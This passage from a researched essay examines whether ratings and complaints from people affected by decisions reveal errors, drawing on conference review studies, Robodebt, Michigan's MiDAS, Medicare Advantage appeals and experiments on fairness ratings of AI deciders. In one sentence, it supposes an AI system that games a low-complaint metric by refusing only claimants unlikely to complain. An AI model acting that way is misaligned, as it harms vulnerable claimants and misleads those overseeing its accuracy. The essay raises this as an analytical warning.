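Asking about particular qualities did not help. Relative to their five-point scale, the gaps in the lower rows are about as large as the 1.41-point gap on the seven-point scale. More specific questions may therefore not prevent outcome-induced bias. But whether a review shows "adequate understanding" is still a matter of judgment, so outcomes may have less effect on answers to questions about plain events.

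The 1.41-point difference is large compared with how much reviews differ in quality. Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the quality of a review from the habits of the person scoring it. In that model, quality has a variance of 0.581, or a standard deviation of about 0.76 points. A review that recommends rejection would therefore have to be nearly two standard deviations better than one that recommends acceptance to get the same score from the paper's author.

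An author might reply that this reflects knowledge rather than bias. Authors understand their papers better than anyone, and a reviewer who misreads a paper is more likely to reject it, a mistake other readers might miss. The matching can't fully rule this out because it uses non-authors' opinions as a stand-in for true quality. But those opinions differed by at most one point within any pair, so even if the accepting review had been a full point better every time, 0.41 points would remain unexplained.

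Authors are also poor judges of how their papers will fare. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked authors at the previous year's conference to estimate the chance that it would accept their paper. Although the question said that the conference had recently accepted about 21% of papers, the median estimate was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%. Estimates above 35% had no relation to whether the paper was accepted. At least 30% of authors whose papers were rejected said that their opinion of their paper had improved after the review process. A review that recommends rejection looks like a mistake to an author who expects acceptance.

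Wang and colleagues quote a similar, older finding about journals. Weber and colleagues reported in 2002 that authors' satisfaction was strongly associated with acceptance of the manuscript but not with the quality of the review.

### From biased ratings to exclusion

The first argument for excluding these ratings is that the bias is large. At NeurIPS, a favorable recommendation raised a review's score more than most real differences in quality did, and in the teaching studies, less effective teachers tended to get higher ratings.

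The bias also appears when people have nothing to gain from their ratings. The scores at NeurIPS had no effect on reviewers or on whether papers were accepted, and the Bocconi questionnaires were anonymous. An organization therefore can't remove the bias by promising people that their answers will have no consequences.

Finally, using the ratings rewards leniency. Prendergast worried about officials who give people what they ask for to avoid complaints, and the same worry applies to professors and reviewers. The radio station WUTC (2014) reported Pellizzari's view that course evaluations may measure, and so motivate, the opposite of good teaching. The evidence for this step is thinner than for the others. The Wellesley study shows that stricter grading loses professors some goodwill, but it does not show that professors raise grades to win it back. Average grades in American colleges have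 risen markedly since the 1960s, which fits the argument, though ratings need not be the cause.

However, the step doesn't depend on anyone changing their behavior. In the Bocconi model, each teacher has a fixed style, and the harm comes from using ratings in hiring and promotion. A university that promotes its best-rated professors will end up with more lenient ones even if nobody changes how they grade. An organization that keeps whichever of two AI systems gets better ratings makes the same kind of selection, even if neither system is trying to raise its ratings.

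### What exclusion would lose

Ratings with a large bias can still contain other information. The best evidence is the Naval Academy study, in which Insler and colleagues used instructor ratings from RateMyProfessors, where students score difficulty separately from overall quality. On their own, higher overall ratings went with worse results in the next course. But students like easy instructors, and once the researchers allowed for difficulty, higher overall ratings went with better results. Difficulty still mattered much more, and people who post on the site are volunteers, often with strong opinions. Even so, the ratings did reflect good teaching, along with a stronger reaction to how hard the course was.

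Ratings can also identify some bad teachers without adjustment. Insler and colleagues found that instructors whom students considered both easy and poor notably reduced later learning, but anyone relying on ratings would mistake the popular easy instructors for good teachers. A trial of author feedback at the PAM 2007 conference, which Wang and colleagues also cite, led to a similar conclusion. Feedback might identify exceptional or problematic reviewers, but it was unclear how to make it a regular part of running a conference.

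A benefits office is in some ways better placed than a university to recover this information, because it knows exactly who won and who lost, while a university has to guess how demanding each course was. Excluding the ratings would give up the chance to adjust them for the outcome, as the estimator built by Wang and colleagues does.

This view also leaves open what to use instead. People with no stake in the decision are the obvious substitute, but Goldberg and colleagues found problems with their ratings too. They padded ten reviews with repeated summaries and other filler, increasing the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding anything of value. They then randomly assigned 458 outside experts to rate either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. When two evaluators of any kind ranked the same two reviews,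 they disagreed on the order about 30% of the time, compared with 50% if they had guessed. The effect of padding (0.56 points) is much smaller than the effect of a favorable recommendation on authors, so outsiders are still the better judges of quality. But an organization that replaces affected people with neutral reviewers should expect to need several opinions on each case and still get some cases wrong.

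Later results are a better standard than anyone's opinion, but they are hard to get. The teaching studies needed random assignment, common exams and years of compulsory courses. Few organizations that decide claims have anything similar. If they drop the ratings without replacing them, they may not find out how well they decide.

The last objection is that a benefits office that ignores what claimants say about its decisions denies them a hearing, and the litigants in New Jersey wanted someone to hear their side. Defenders of exclusion can fairly answer that an office can keep ratings out of promotions and comparisons between systems and still read people's comments. That answer works only if somebody does read them. Many of the NeurIPS authors who said that a reviewer had not understood their paper were probably just disappointed, but some must have been right. Their scores look the same,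 and the only way to tell who was right is to check the paper.

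## The view that complaints from losing parties reveal errors

A complaint or appeal can prompt a check that would show which of the disappointed NeurIPS authors were right. People who favor this approach accept that losing parties are biased and that many are mistaken. They propose treating each complaint as a report that a particular decision may be wrong, and having someone review the case. The complainant's bias then does less damage because nobody averages the complaint into a score.

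### What losing parties know

The best argument for listening to people who lose is that they often know facts that the system lacks. This was true of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that demanded repayment of welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission describes how it worked in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). An automated process took a person's annual earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year's 26 fortnights (two-week periods). It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they couldn't, it demanded money back.

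Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no earnings. The system averages the annual total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and treats the person as having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. It has only the annual total, so it lacks the date the job ended, which the claimant knows.

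People who lose may also know things about their own needs that a rule doesn't take into account. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, describes a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome whose insurer refused to pay for a walker, at an estimated cost of $112, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare's coverage rule for walkers contained no such limit, and the office's physicians concluded that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane.

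Complaints can be especially useful when a computer makes the decisions, because one programming mistake can spoil many cases, while a clerk who overlooks a document spoils only one. The same watchdog found that an insurer had refused to pay $108 for physical therapy because its software picked the wrong taxpayer number for the clinic. The insurer then reported that the mistake might have affected 163 other payment requests. An audit uncovered this case, but a complaint could have exposed the same fault.

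### Two systems whose losers were right

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS accused people who had claimed unemployment benefits of fraud. Government Technology reports that many faced bills for tens of thousands of dollars, because the state charged quadruple penalties, and that the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. Some appealed. The judges' decisions and internal records suggested that the system was using faulty data, but officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem.

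The state eventually reviewed every fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015, including those that nobody had appealed. Michigan's Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), gave these results for the cases without an appeal:

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
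| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases, or 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). An earlier review of some of the cases had found the system wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Another 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals. So most people accused of fraud did not appeal, and most of those who did not appeal were wrongly accused.

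The agency added that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. In those cases, only the finding of fraud was wrong. People who knew they had been overpaid might well have thought an appeal was hopeless. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, as Carr (2024) describes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

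Robodebt was larger, raising A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. Some took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions afresh. A royal commission later counted 431 decisions in which the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, and 114 that accepted averaging, as The Canberra Times reports in *Like reading your own obituary*. The department did not appeal the adverse rulings to a court or change its method.

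Other safeguards also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled that investigation. The royal commission said that a minister's media strategy had undermined the credibility of complaints (quoted by the blog North Coast Voices). Averaging stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it broke social security law. The Federal Court said, in a judgment quoted in the Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024), that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the tribunal or by appealing its decisions to settle the law.

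These two cases became public scandals because the complainants were right. Agencies also receive many complaints without merit, but these don't lead to public inquiries. The cases therefore show that complaints can reveal a serious fault that official checks miss, but they don't show how often complaints are correct.

### How often appeals succeed

Some of the best recent figures come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, and about half of its members get their coverage from private insurers through Medicare Advantage. Many treatments require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives care. Some insurers use AI to review these requests. A patient or doctor can appeal a refusal, first to the insurer itself.

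KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7% of the total. The 2025 figures below come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). They also cover Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes, and the marketplace where individuals buy their own insurance. The June 2024 figures come from two reviews by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

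| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage, inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | not given | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | not given | 36% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | not given | 67% |
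| Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025 | not given | 47% |
| Individual marketplace, largest insurers, 2025 | not given | 43% |

The fall in the success rate of Medicare Advantage appeals from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change, because the 2025 figure covers only the largest insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Success rates also vary between insurers, from 14% to 86% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth, the largest company in this market, reversed 99.7% of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed, as Becker's reports in *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

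Most of the people refused skilled nursing (82%) did not appeal, and their cases may have been quite different, so the 95% figure does not show that 95% of all the denials were wrong.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

System A, the more careful of the two systems in the worked example, denies 420 claims, 360 correctly and 60 (14%) wrongly. Suppose appeals come from half of the people wrongly denied and a tenth of those rightly denied, for a total of 30 + 36 = 66. If the appeals office decides every case correctly, 30 appeals succeed, and the reversal rate is 45%. The 40 people to whom System A wrongly granted benefits don't appear in these figures, because they have no reason to appeal.

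In general, if there are *w* wrongful and *r* rightful denials, and the shares of each group who appeal are *p* and *q*, then

reversal rate = *pw* / (*pw* + *qr*)

while the share of denials that are wrong is *w* / (*w* + *r*). The two are equal only if *p* = *q*, meaning that people appeal equally often whether or not the denial was right. The office can't find *p* and *q* in its appeal records, because it would have to know which of the denials that nobody appealed were wrong.

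The reversal rate can therefore change when the decisions don't. Suppose the office makes its appeal form longer, and half of the rightly denied people who would have appealed give up. That leaves 30 + 18 = 48 appeals, and the reversal rate rises to 63%. A newspaper might report that the system had become less accurate, even though it had decided every claim the same way.

Figures from 2019 show that the gap can be very wide. For its 2022 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General started with a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts checked the files, and physicians reviewed those that raised medical questions. The office estimated that 13% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. By KFF's count, people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80%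 of those appeals.

If that week was typical, 13% of all denials were wrong, and appeals reversed about 6% (80% of the 7.5% that were appealed). Appeals would then have corrected at most about half of the wrongful denials. Selection alone could explain the gap between 13% and 80% only if about 46% of wrongly refused patients appealed, roughly 27 times the 1.7% rate among those rightly refused. That is possible, since doctors can appeal on a patient's behalf and may know which refusals break the rules, but other things probably raise the reversal rate as well.

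New evidence can lead to a reversal. An insurer may refuse a request because a document is missing, then approve it when the doctor sends the document. Michigan's agency noted that people often present facts at appeal hearings that it had not seen before. In such cases, the original refusal was wrong given the full facts, but a more accurate model would have made the same mistake with the same file, whereas a clearer application form might have prevented it.

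When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two kinds of coverage don't have this automatic review. According to KFF, the Inspector General has suggested that it may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully at appeals, which would help explain their higher reversal rate. If so, part of the difference between 67% and 43% reflects how insurers handle appeals rather than how accurate their first decisions were.

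A reversal rate can also understate how often decisions are wrong. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges reversed or changed the unemployment agency's decision in 41% of cases, while 85% of the unappealed fraud findings made by the agency's computer system, MiDAS, did not survive review. The comparison is loose because the judges' cases were of all kinds and mostly later than the MiDAS findings, but 41% would still have been far too low an estimate of how often the computer wrongly found fraud.

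### How complainers differ from everyone else

Comparing people who speak up with people who stay silent is usually hard because nobody has data on the silent ones. Conferences that publish their review scores are an exception. In *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners*, Zhu, Yin and Zhang (2025) collected posts from Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, in which authors discussed the reviews of their own papers at large AI conferences. They compared these papers with all the papers submitted.

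Authors whose papers were accepted were more likely to post their decisions. Across eight comparisons, the conferences had accepted 30.4% of papers on average, but the acceptance rate was 62.6% among papers whose authors reported a decision on Zhihu and 56.9% among those on Reddit. Someone relying on these posts would think the acceptance rate was about twice what it was.

Rejected authors who posted were also unusual in having papers with high review scores. At one conference, ICLR, Zhu and colleagues could compare them with all rejected authors over two years. For each site and year, they averaged the review scores of the rejected papers that authors posted about. The four averages were higher than the scores of 80%, 97%, 99% and 99% of all rejected papers. On Reddit in 2025, the rejected papers had a slightly higher average score than the accepted ones (6.53 against 6.45). Accepted authors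 who posted had scores close to the average for accepted papers.

The results for rejected authors support the case for listening to complaints. Authors whose papers were near misses complained much more than authors whose papers had scored badly, and wrong rejections seem most likely among near misses. In the formula, *p* was probably higher than *q*. But the same pattern makes complaints a poor measure of how often a conference makes mistakes, because someone who read only the complaints would conclude that the conference mostly rejected good papers.

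This evidence is limited because a high score does not prove that a rejection was wrong, and a post on Reddit takes less effort than a formal appeal. The authors could also see from their review scores how close they had come to acceptance. A benefits claimant who gets a one-line refusal can't tell how close they came, so the difference between *p* and *q* may be smaller for claimants.

### Who lacks the means to complain

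People may stay silent because they accept a decision, or because they can't contest it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that some people lack the resources, capacity or knowledge to seek review. Social security appeals to the Australian tribunal are free, but some others cost between A$1,121 and A$3,496, and cases took 38 weeks on average in 2023–24. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency allow for people who lack access to technology, struggle with digital services, move around a lot or live in remote areas. It also recommended a clear path to review and a plain explanation of the process wherever the government automates decisions.

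People who know the facts may also be unable to prove them. Robodebt demands went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might remember exactly when a job ended but no longer have the payslips.

Illness is another obstacle to appealing. A patient whose insurer refuses a stay in a skilled nursing facility has usually just been in hospital. Insurers refused such requests for 40% of nursing home residents and 11% of other patients, and the residents seem unlikely to be those best able to fight a refusal. KFF also found that the share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, which may explain some of the gap, but the range suggests appeals depend on more than how many mistakes an insurer makes.

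If an office corrects only the errors that people complain about, it can also create an inequality that the original decisions didn't have. Suppose half of System A's 60 wrongful denials go to people with a relative or adviser who can help them, and half to people without one. If 24 of the first 30 appeal and win, but only 6 of the other 30 do, then 6 errors remain among people with help and four times as many, 24, among people without.

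### What an office can do with complaints

When a reviewer upholds a complaint because the system misapplied a rule or misread a fact, the office knows that the system made at least one error of that kind. The 30 successful appeals in the example show that System A wrongly denied at least 30 claims. The true number could be 30 or more, and here it is 60.

The office can learn more by finding out why the decision was wrong and looking for the same fault in other cases, including those of people who never complained. Michigan's review did this late but thoroughly, and most of the people it cleared had not appealed. Australia's welfare agencies had no system for examining tribunal decisions and learning from them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since recommended that agencies give their senior executives quarterly reports on tribunal results, including settled cases. Without such reports, an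 agency can settle each strong case separately and keep applying a faulty rule to everyone else. Complaints can also help an office choose which cases to audit.

The number of complaints is much less useful for choosing between systems. System B, which grants every claim, would receive no appeals despite its 400 wrongful grants. Rewarding staff or software for a low number of complaints also creates an incentive to grant claims that should fail, which was Prendergast's worry, and an incentive to make appeals more difficult. A system that could predict who would complain might even learn to refuse only the people who wouldn't.

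## How strongly outcomes drive ratings of AI decisions

Checking complaints one by one avoids the question of what a rating means, on which the first two views differ. If fair procedures let people judge more than whether they won, people refused by a well-run AI system should still give it decent ratings. But if ratings mostly reflect winning, a better procedure should make little difference once people know the result. Most of the research behind both views involved human decision-makers, but several experiments have since tested the question with AI, or with software that participants believed was AI.

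### A random pass or fail

Later work often refers to an experiment in which Wang and colleagues told 579 crowdworkers at random that they had passed or failed. The workers believed that the qualification at stake was real. They first read a short description of the algorithm. The descriptions differed in who had built it, whether it used machine learning or hand-coded rules, whether the organization published details about it, and whether staff reviewed its decisions. The workers also saw the algorithm's error rates for different groups. After passing a quiz on all this, they got their result and rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale.

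Failing lowered a worker's rating of the algorithm by 1.04 points, and very unequal error rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, lowered it by 0.40. Workers who passed under a biased algorithm therefore gave higher ratings, on average, than workers who failed under an unbiased one. Passing or failing accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings, the unequal error rates for about 2%, and all the features of the procedure together for less than 1%.

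The workers may still have cared about the procedure. Each feature was described in only a sentence or so, and Wang and colleagues suspect that some workers didn't believe the descriptions. Workers also disagreed about what made a process fair. One wanted more human oversight, while another liked that no Amazon employee could make a mistake. If half of people want a human involved and half don't, the average effect of human involvement can be zero even though everyone cares about it.

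The procedure also changed how workers reacted to bias. For an algorithm with hand-coded rules, no published details and no human review, unequal error rates lowered the rating by about 1.07 points if an outside company had built it, but by 0.1 points or less if the organization's own staff had. Publishing details made bias lower ratings by about half a point more, perhaps because workers expected more of an organization that was open about its methods. What workers read about the procedure therefore affected their ratings, but much less than their own result did.

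### Allocations in Germany

*AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested more kinds of decision on 929 adults in Germany. Each participant went through four allocations: tasks at work, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. They entered their preferences, which an AI supposedly weighed against those of 40 other people, and then learned whether they had got what they wanted. Each participant got what they wanted in two of the four allocations, which the researchers picked at random. Some participants got no explanation of how the AI worked. Others read either a short list of the factors it considered or a long technical account with a diagram of a neural network.

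A favorable decision raised ratings of the outcome's fairness by 1.44 points on a five-point scale, ratings of the procedure's fairness by 0.83, and trust in the AI by 0.65. The effect on the procedure ratings is the most informative, because each participant got the same level of explanation all four times but still rated the procedure as fairer when the AI decided in their favor.

The explanations made no difference on average. Because a small study can miss a real effect, Esch and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect. These were close to zero, which is positive evidence that the explanations had no overall effect. There was also evidence against explanations mattering more to people who received unfavorable decisions, although research on human decision-makers suggests they should.

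In both experiments, people learned about the procedure before the result. If Van den Bos and colleagues were right, that order should have made the procedure count for more in their ratings. These findings give an office little reason to expect more balanced ratings from explaining its procedure before it announces a decision, though neither experiment tested collecting the ratings before the announcement as well.

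Participants in the online experiment knew they would not receive a garden plot, but the same university's study of course topics had real, if small, stakes. Esch and colleagues followed 329 students in 39 courses who needed a topic for a presentation or project. Some lecturers said an AI would assign the topics. Others claimed to do it themselves and took a two- or three-minute break to make this believable. In fact, the same matching algorithm assigned the topics every time. In about half of the courses, the lecturer also told students the process was fair.

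Neither statement changed the ratings. The overall fairness ratings were about five times as likely if the supposed decider had no effect as if it had one. But students who liked their topic gave higher ratings on every measure, including how respectfully they felt the decider had treated them.

This is weaker evidence about outcomes than the two randomized experiments. The students rated the process and how favorable their topic was in the same survey, so a student annoyed with the process may also have rated the topic lower. Telling people that a process is fair also gives them no information to judge it by.

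### Whether an AI decider gets different treatment

If outcomes affect ratings of AI systems and of people to different degrees, an organization will have trouble comparing its new system with its old staff. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) examined this in six experiments with 2,794 participants. In the first, students imagined being an intern in a dispute with another intern over project credit and a job offer. Either a human resources manager or an AI system settled it. Losing lowered the manager's fairness rating by 1.84 points out of seven and the AI's by 0.89. In the second experiment, American adults imagined a similar dispute over a bonus, and the drops were 2.35 and 1.51 points.

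People who won rated the AI and the manager about the same. People who lost rated the AI higher than the manager, by 0.72 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. Choi and Chao's explanation is that people who lose look for a reason, and can blame a manager's feelings more easily than an AI's. In a later experiment, a reminder that AI can be biased reduced the AI's advantage.

*How Gender and Type of Algorithmic Group Discrimination Influence Ratings* (Utz, 2024) describes ten studies by Yalcin and colleagues in which people who got good news thought somewhat better of a company if a human, rather than an algorithm, had made the decision. After bad news, it made no difference who had decided. This differs from the pattern above in which group cares who decides, but in both cases the gap between the two groups' ratings was smaller for algorithms. The course-topic study, however,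 found evidence against any difference in that gap between algorithms and humans.

When an organization replaces staff with software, ratings could change even if every decision, and therefore accuracy, stays the same. Ratings would rise among people with unfavorable outcomes, based on Choi and Chao's evidence, and fall among people with favorable outcomes, based on Yalcin's.

### Money and principles

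In most of these experiments, participants had little to judge except their own result. Participants in *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) had more information. They earned tokens, which they would later exchange for money, by winning a coin toss (luck), counting zeros in a grid (effort) and solving a puzzle (talent). A human or an algorithm then redistributed the tokens between the two players in each pair. Both players saw who had earned what and how the decider had divided the tokens, and they rated the decision on seven-point scales.

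Several divisions were defensible, such as sharing everything equally or leaving everything alone. About one decision in ten fitted none of the usual principles of fairness. For instance, such a decision might redistribute the tokens a player had worked for but leave the coin-toss winnings alone. Players rated these decisions 1.38 points less fair than others, whereas losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by 0.72 points. Players readily accepted principles that differed from their own. One player who had gained from an unprincipled division still said it was unfair to the other player.

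This is the best evidence among these experiments that people's ratings reflect more than what they got. But comparing 1.38 with 0.72 understates the effect of self-interest, because the statistical model counts the gap between the two players separately. If a player who is 100 coin-toss tokens ahead has to share them equally, that player's fairness rating falls by 0.72 points for losing tokens and by another 0.44 for losing the lead. The total drop of nearly 1.2 points is not far below the 1.38-point penalty for an unprincipled decision.

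Chugunova and Luhan also isolated the effect of money. Players rated the decisions before they knew what each color of token was worth, then learned the values and rated one decision again. The decision had not changed, but the more money a player turned out to have earned, the more their fairness rating rose.

Of the algorithm's decisions, 12% were unprincipled, compared with 5% of the humans', because the algorithm dealt with each color of token separately. Players rated the algorithm lower for this defect. They could do so because they saw everything relevant to the decision, including the other player's tokens, whereas a benefits claimant sees only one file and a letter.

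The table puts the main results on a common footing, by dividing each effect by the distance between the lowest and highest possible rating.

| Experiment | What the person experienced | Effect on fairness rating | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failing instead of passing | −1.04 | 17% |
| Esch and colleagues, online | Losing instead of winning (procedure) | −0.83 | 21% |
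| Esch and colleagues, online | Losing instead of winning (outcome) | −1.44 | 36% |
| Choi and Chao, job offer | Losing, AI decider | −0.89 | 15% |
| Choi and Chao, job offer | Losing, human decider | −1.84 | 31% |
| Choi and Chao, bonus | Losing, AI decider | −1.51 | 25% |
| Choi and Chao, bonus | Losing, human decider | −2.35 | 39% |
| Chugunova and Luhan | Losing tokens, either decider | −0.72 | 12% |

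The questions and settings differ too much for a precise comparison, but the two experiments in which participants thought the result was real produced effects at the lower end. People in an imaginary dispute know almost nothing except who won, so the result may influence their ratings more than it would in a real dispute.

### When reasons do help

The main evidence on the other side comes from Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, who gave 4,250 people in Germany three short stories about decisions by public authorities. An asylum seeker asks to move closer to his sister, a mother applies for a daycare place, and a graduate applies to a master's program. Either a human or an automated system decides. Some participants read only the decision. Others also read one of these:

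- a statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations
- the rule itself
- the rule and how it led to this result in this person's case
- the rule and what would have had to be different for another result

People thought the human decisions were fairer overall. Reasons tailored to the case raised ratings of both the human and the automated system more than the rule alone did. They raised the automated system's ratings more, so the gap narrowed and in some cases effectively closed.

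Imaginary scenarios don't explain the disagreement, because the participants in Choi and Chao's disputes and the German allocations were also imagining their situations, and the outcomes still mattered a great deal to them. Henning and Langenbach's experiment differs because the decisions were about somebody else. A reader who will never apply for that daycare place has no reason to resent the refusal and can consider the explanation on its merits. The experiment also didn't compare favorable decisions with unfavorable ones, so it can't show whether reasons matter more or less than a favorable outcome.

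The explanations also differed. The short version in the German allocations listed the factors the AI considered, much like the bare rule in Henning and Langenbach's experiment. The long version described the AI's workings in more detail. Neither explained why participants hadn't got the kindergarten place. The lecturers who called their process fair gave even less explanation, about as much as a letter that mentions "applicable regulations". If only reasons about the particular case make much difference, these studies would have found no effect of explanation whether or not participants had a stake.

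The results may conflict because people stop caring about reasons when they lose something themselves, or because the researchers who gave people a stake tested poor reasons. Both may be partly true. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people real results and then giving half of them a specific reason for their result. The second explanation is more favorable to the procedural view, but an organization should be careful with it because a convincing reason can accompany a wrong decision. If reasons raise the ratings of right and wrong refusals equally, the ratings will be higher but no more informative about which refusals were right.

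### AI reviewers at a conference

A pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, shows how hard it is to interpret such ratings outside an experiment. The conference gave papers an AI-written review as well as human ones. In a survey, authors and committee members preferred the AI reviews on several dimensions, but the AI reviews carried no scores, which may partly explain the preference.

Human reviewers could give a paper a bad score but the AI could not, so a difference in how authors rated the two kinds of review could reflect the verdict as well as the source. At NeurIPS, authors rated reviews that recommended acceptance 1.41 points higher, out of seven, than similar reviews that recommended rejection. Suppose authors at another conference rate accepting reviews 5.4, rejecting reviews 4.0, and AI reviews, which have no verdict, halfway between at 4.7. If three-quarters of the human reviews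 recommend rejection, the human average is 4.35. The AI reviews would be rated 0.35 points higher even if the two kinds were equally good.

The AI reviews may still have been better, despite that calculation. Committee members had less reason to mind a paper's bad scores, so their preference for the AI reviews is stronger evidence of quality, although the NeurIPS experiment found that neutral readers can prefer a review just because it is longer. The survey's overall comparison can't show whether people preferred the AI reviews for their writing or because they didn't say whether to accept the paper. To separate the two, the organizers could hide the scores on the human reviews, or have the AI give scores too and compare reviews with the same verdict.

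### Right and wrong decisions

None of these experiments varied whether a decision was right independently of whether the person liked it. Wang and colleagues came close by varying error rates, but this changed who was affected by errors more than the number of errors. If half the workers are men and half are women, both versions of the algorithm get about 6.5% of cases wrong. The workers also could not tell whether their own result was an error.

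Utz's first experiment suggests that error rates are hard for people to judge. The 594 participants imagined applying for a loan and saw what share of men and what share of women had received loans they couldn't repay. In one version, the shares were 10.8% of men and 6.2% of women, so the algorithm was too generous to men. Only 47% of participants understood that it favored men, and 29% thought it favored women. When the shares were almost identical, only 30% realized that the algorithm treated everyone alike.

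The other designs leave out correctness in different ways. In the German allocations, there was no right answer to who should have the garden plot. Choi and Chao's disputes didn't establish which employee deserved the bonus. In two of their other experiments, every participant played an employee who had caused a car accident while speeding, so nobody could be punished for something they hadn't done. Chugunova and Luhan's unprincipled decisions come closest to wrong ones, though a decision can follow a principle and still be based on a misreading of the facts.

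This gap matters because the effect of winning mixes *f*, the weight people put on a favorable outcome, with *c*, the weight they put on correctness. As in the worked example, winning raises the rating by *f* + *c* for someone with a valid claim and by *f* − *c* for someone with an invalid one. If a share *v* of participants have valid claims, then

average effect of winning = *f* + (2*v* − 1) × *c*

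Suppose an experiment finds an effect of one point. If half of the claims are valid, *f* must be 1. But if all the claims are valid, *f* could be 0 and *c* could be 1, which would mean that people cared only about correctness and the losers were right to complain. A large gap between winners' and losers' ratings therefore does not by itself show that ratings ignore whether decisions are right.

In the crowdworker experiment, 153 of the workers said before they got their result that they expected to fail. To them, a pass should have looked like a mistake, or at least a surprise. If they had cared more about correctness than about passing, they would have rated the algorithm lower when it passed them, but they rated it higher. So for this group, *f* seems to have been larger than *c*, and when that is true, granting every claim produces the best ratings.

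The evidence is at best suggestive, because people can expect to fail without thinking they deserve to. One woman over 54 expected to fail because the error rates showed that the algorithm did badly with women and older workers. She might still have thought a pass was the right decision.

A direct test would use cases with a known answer. Researchers could give each participant a valid or invalid claim and pay them if the system approves it. The system would approve or deny claims at random, so that correct and wrongful approvals and denials all came up often. Comparing ratings of correct and wrongful decisions among people who got the same result would show how much correctness matters to them. Researchers could also show half of the participants the rules. If people don't rate correct decisions higher, this would show whether they don't care about correctness or can't recognize it.

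## Whether satisfied patients are better treated

Medicine comes closer to the missing test, because there is often good evidence about what a doctor should have done. Antibiotics don't cure a cold, so a doctor who refuses to prescribe them for one is usually right, even if the patient leaves annoyed. Medicine has also long rewarded good ratings. American health plans use patient surveys to evaluate doctors and set their bonuses, and Medicare bases part of its payments to hospitals on such surveys. If patients rate doctors on what they got rather than on whether it was good for them, the best-rated doctors may be the ones who treat too much.

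### Satisfaction, spending and death

The best-known evidence for that worry is *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), by Fenton, Jerant and colleagues. They used a national survey that follows the same Americans for two years, with data on 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor. They compared the most satisfied quarter with the least satisfied, adjusting for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care.

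| What happened later | Most satisfied quarter, compared with the least satisfied |
|---|---|
| Odds of visiting an emergency department | 8% lower |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher |
| Total medical spending | 8.8% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher |
| Risk of death, over an average of 3.9 years | 26% higher |

The last figure rests on 1,396 deaths and is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 5% to 53%.

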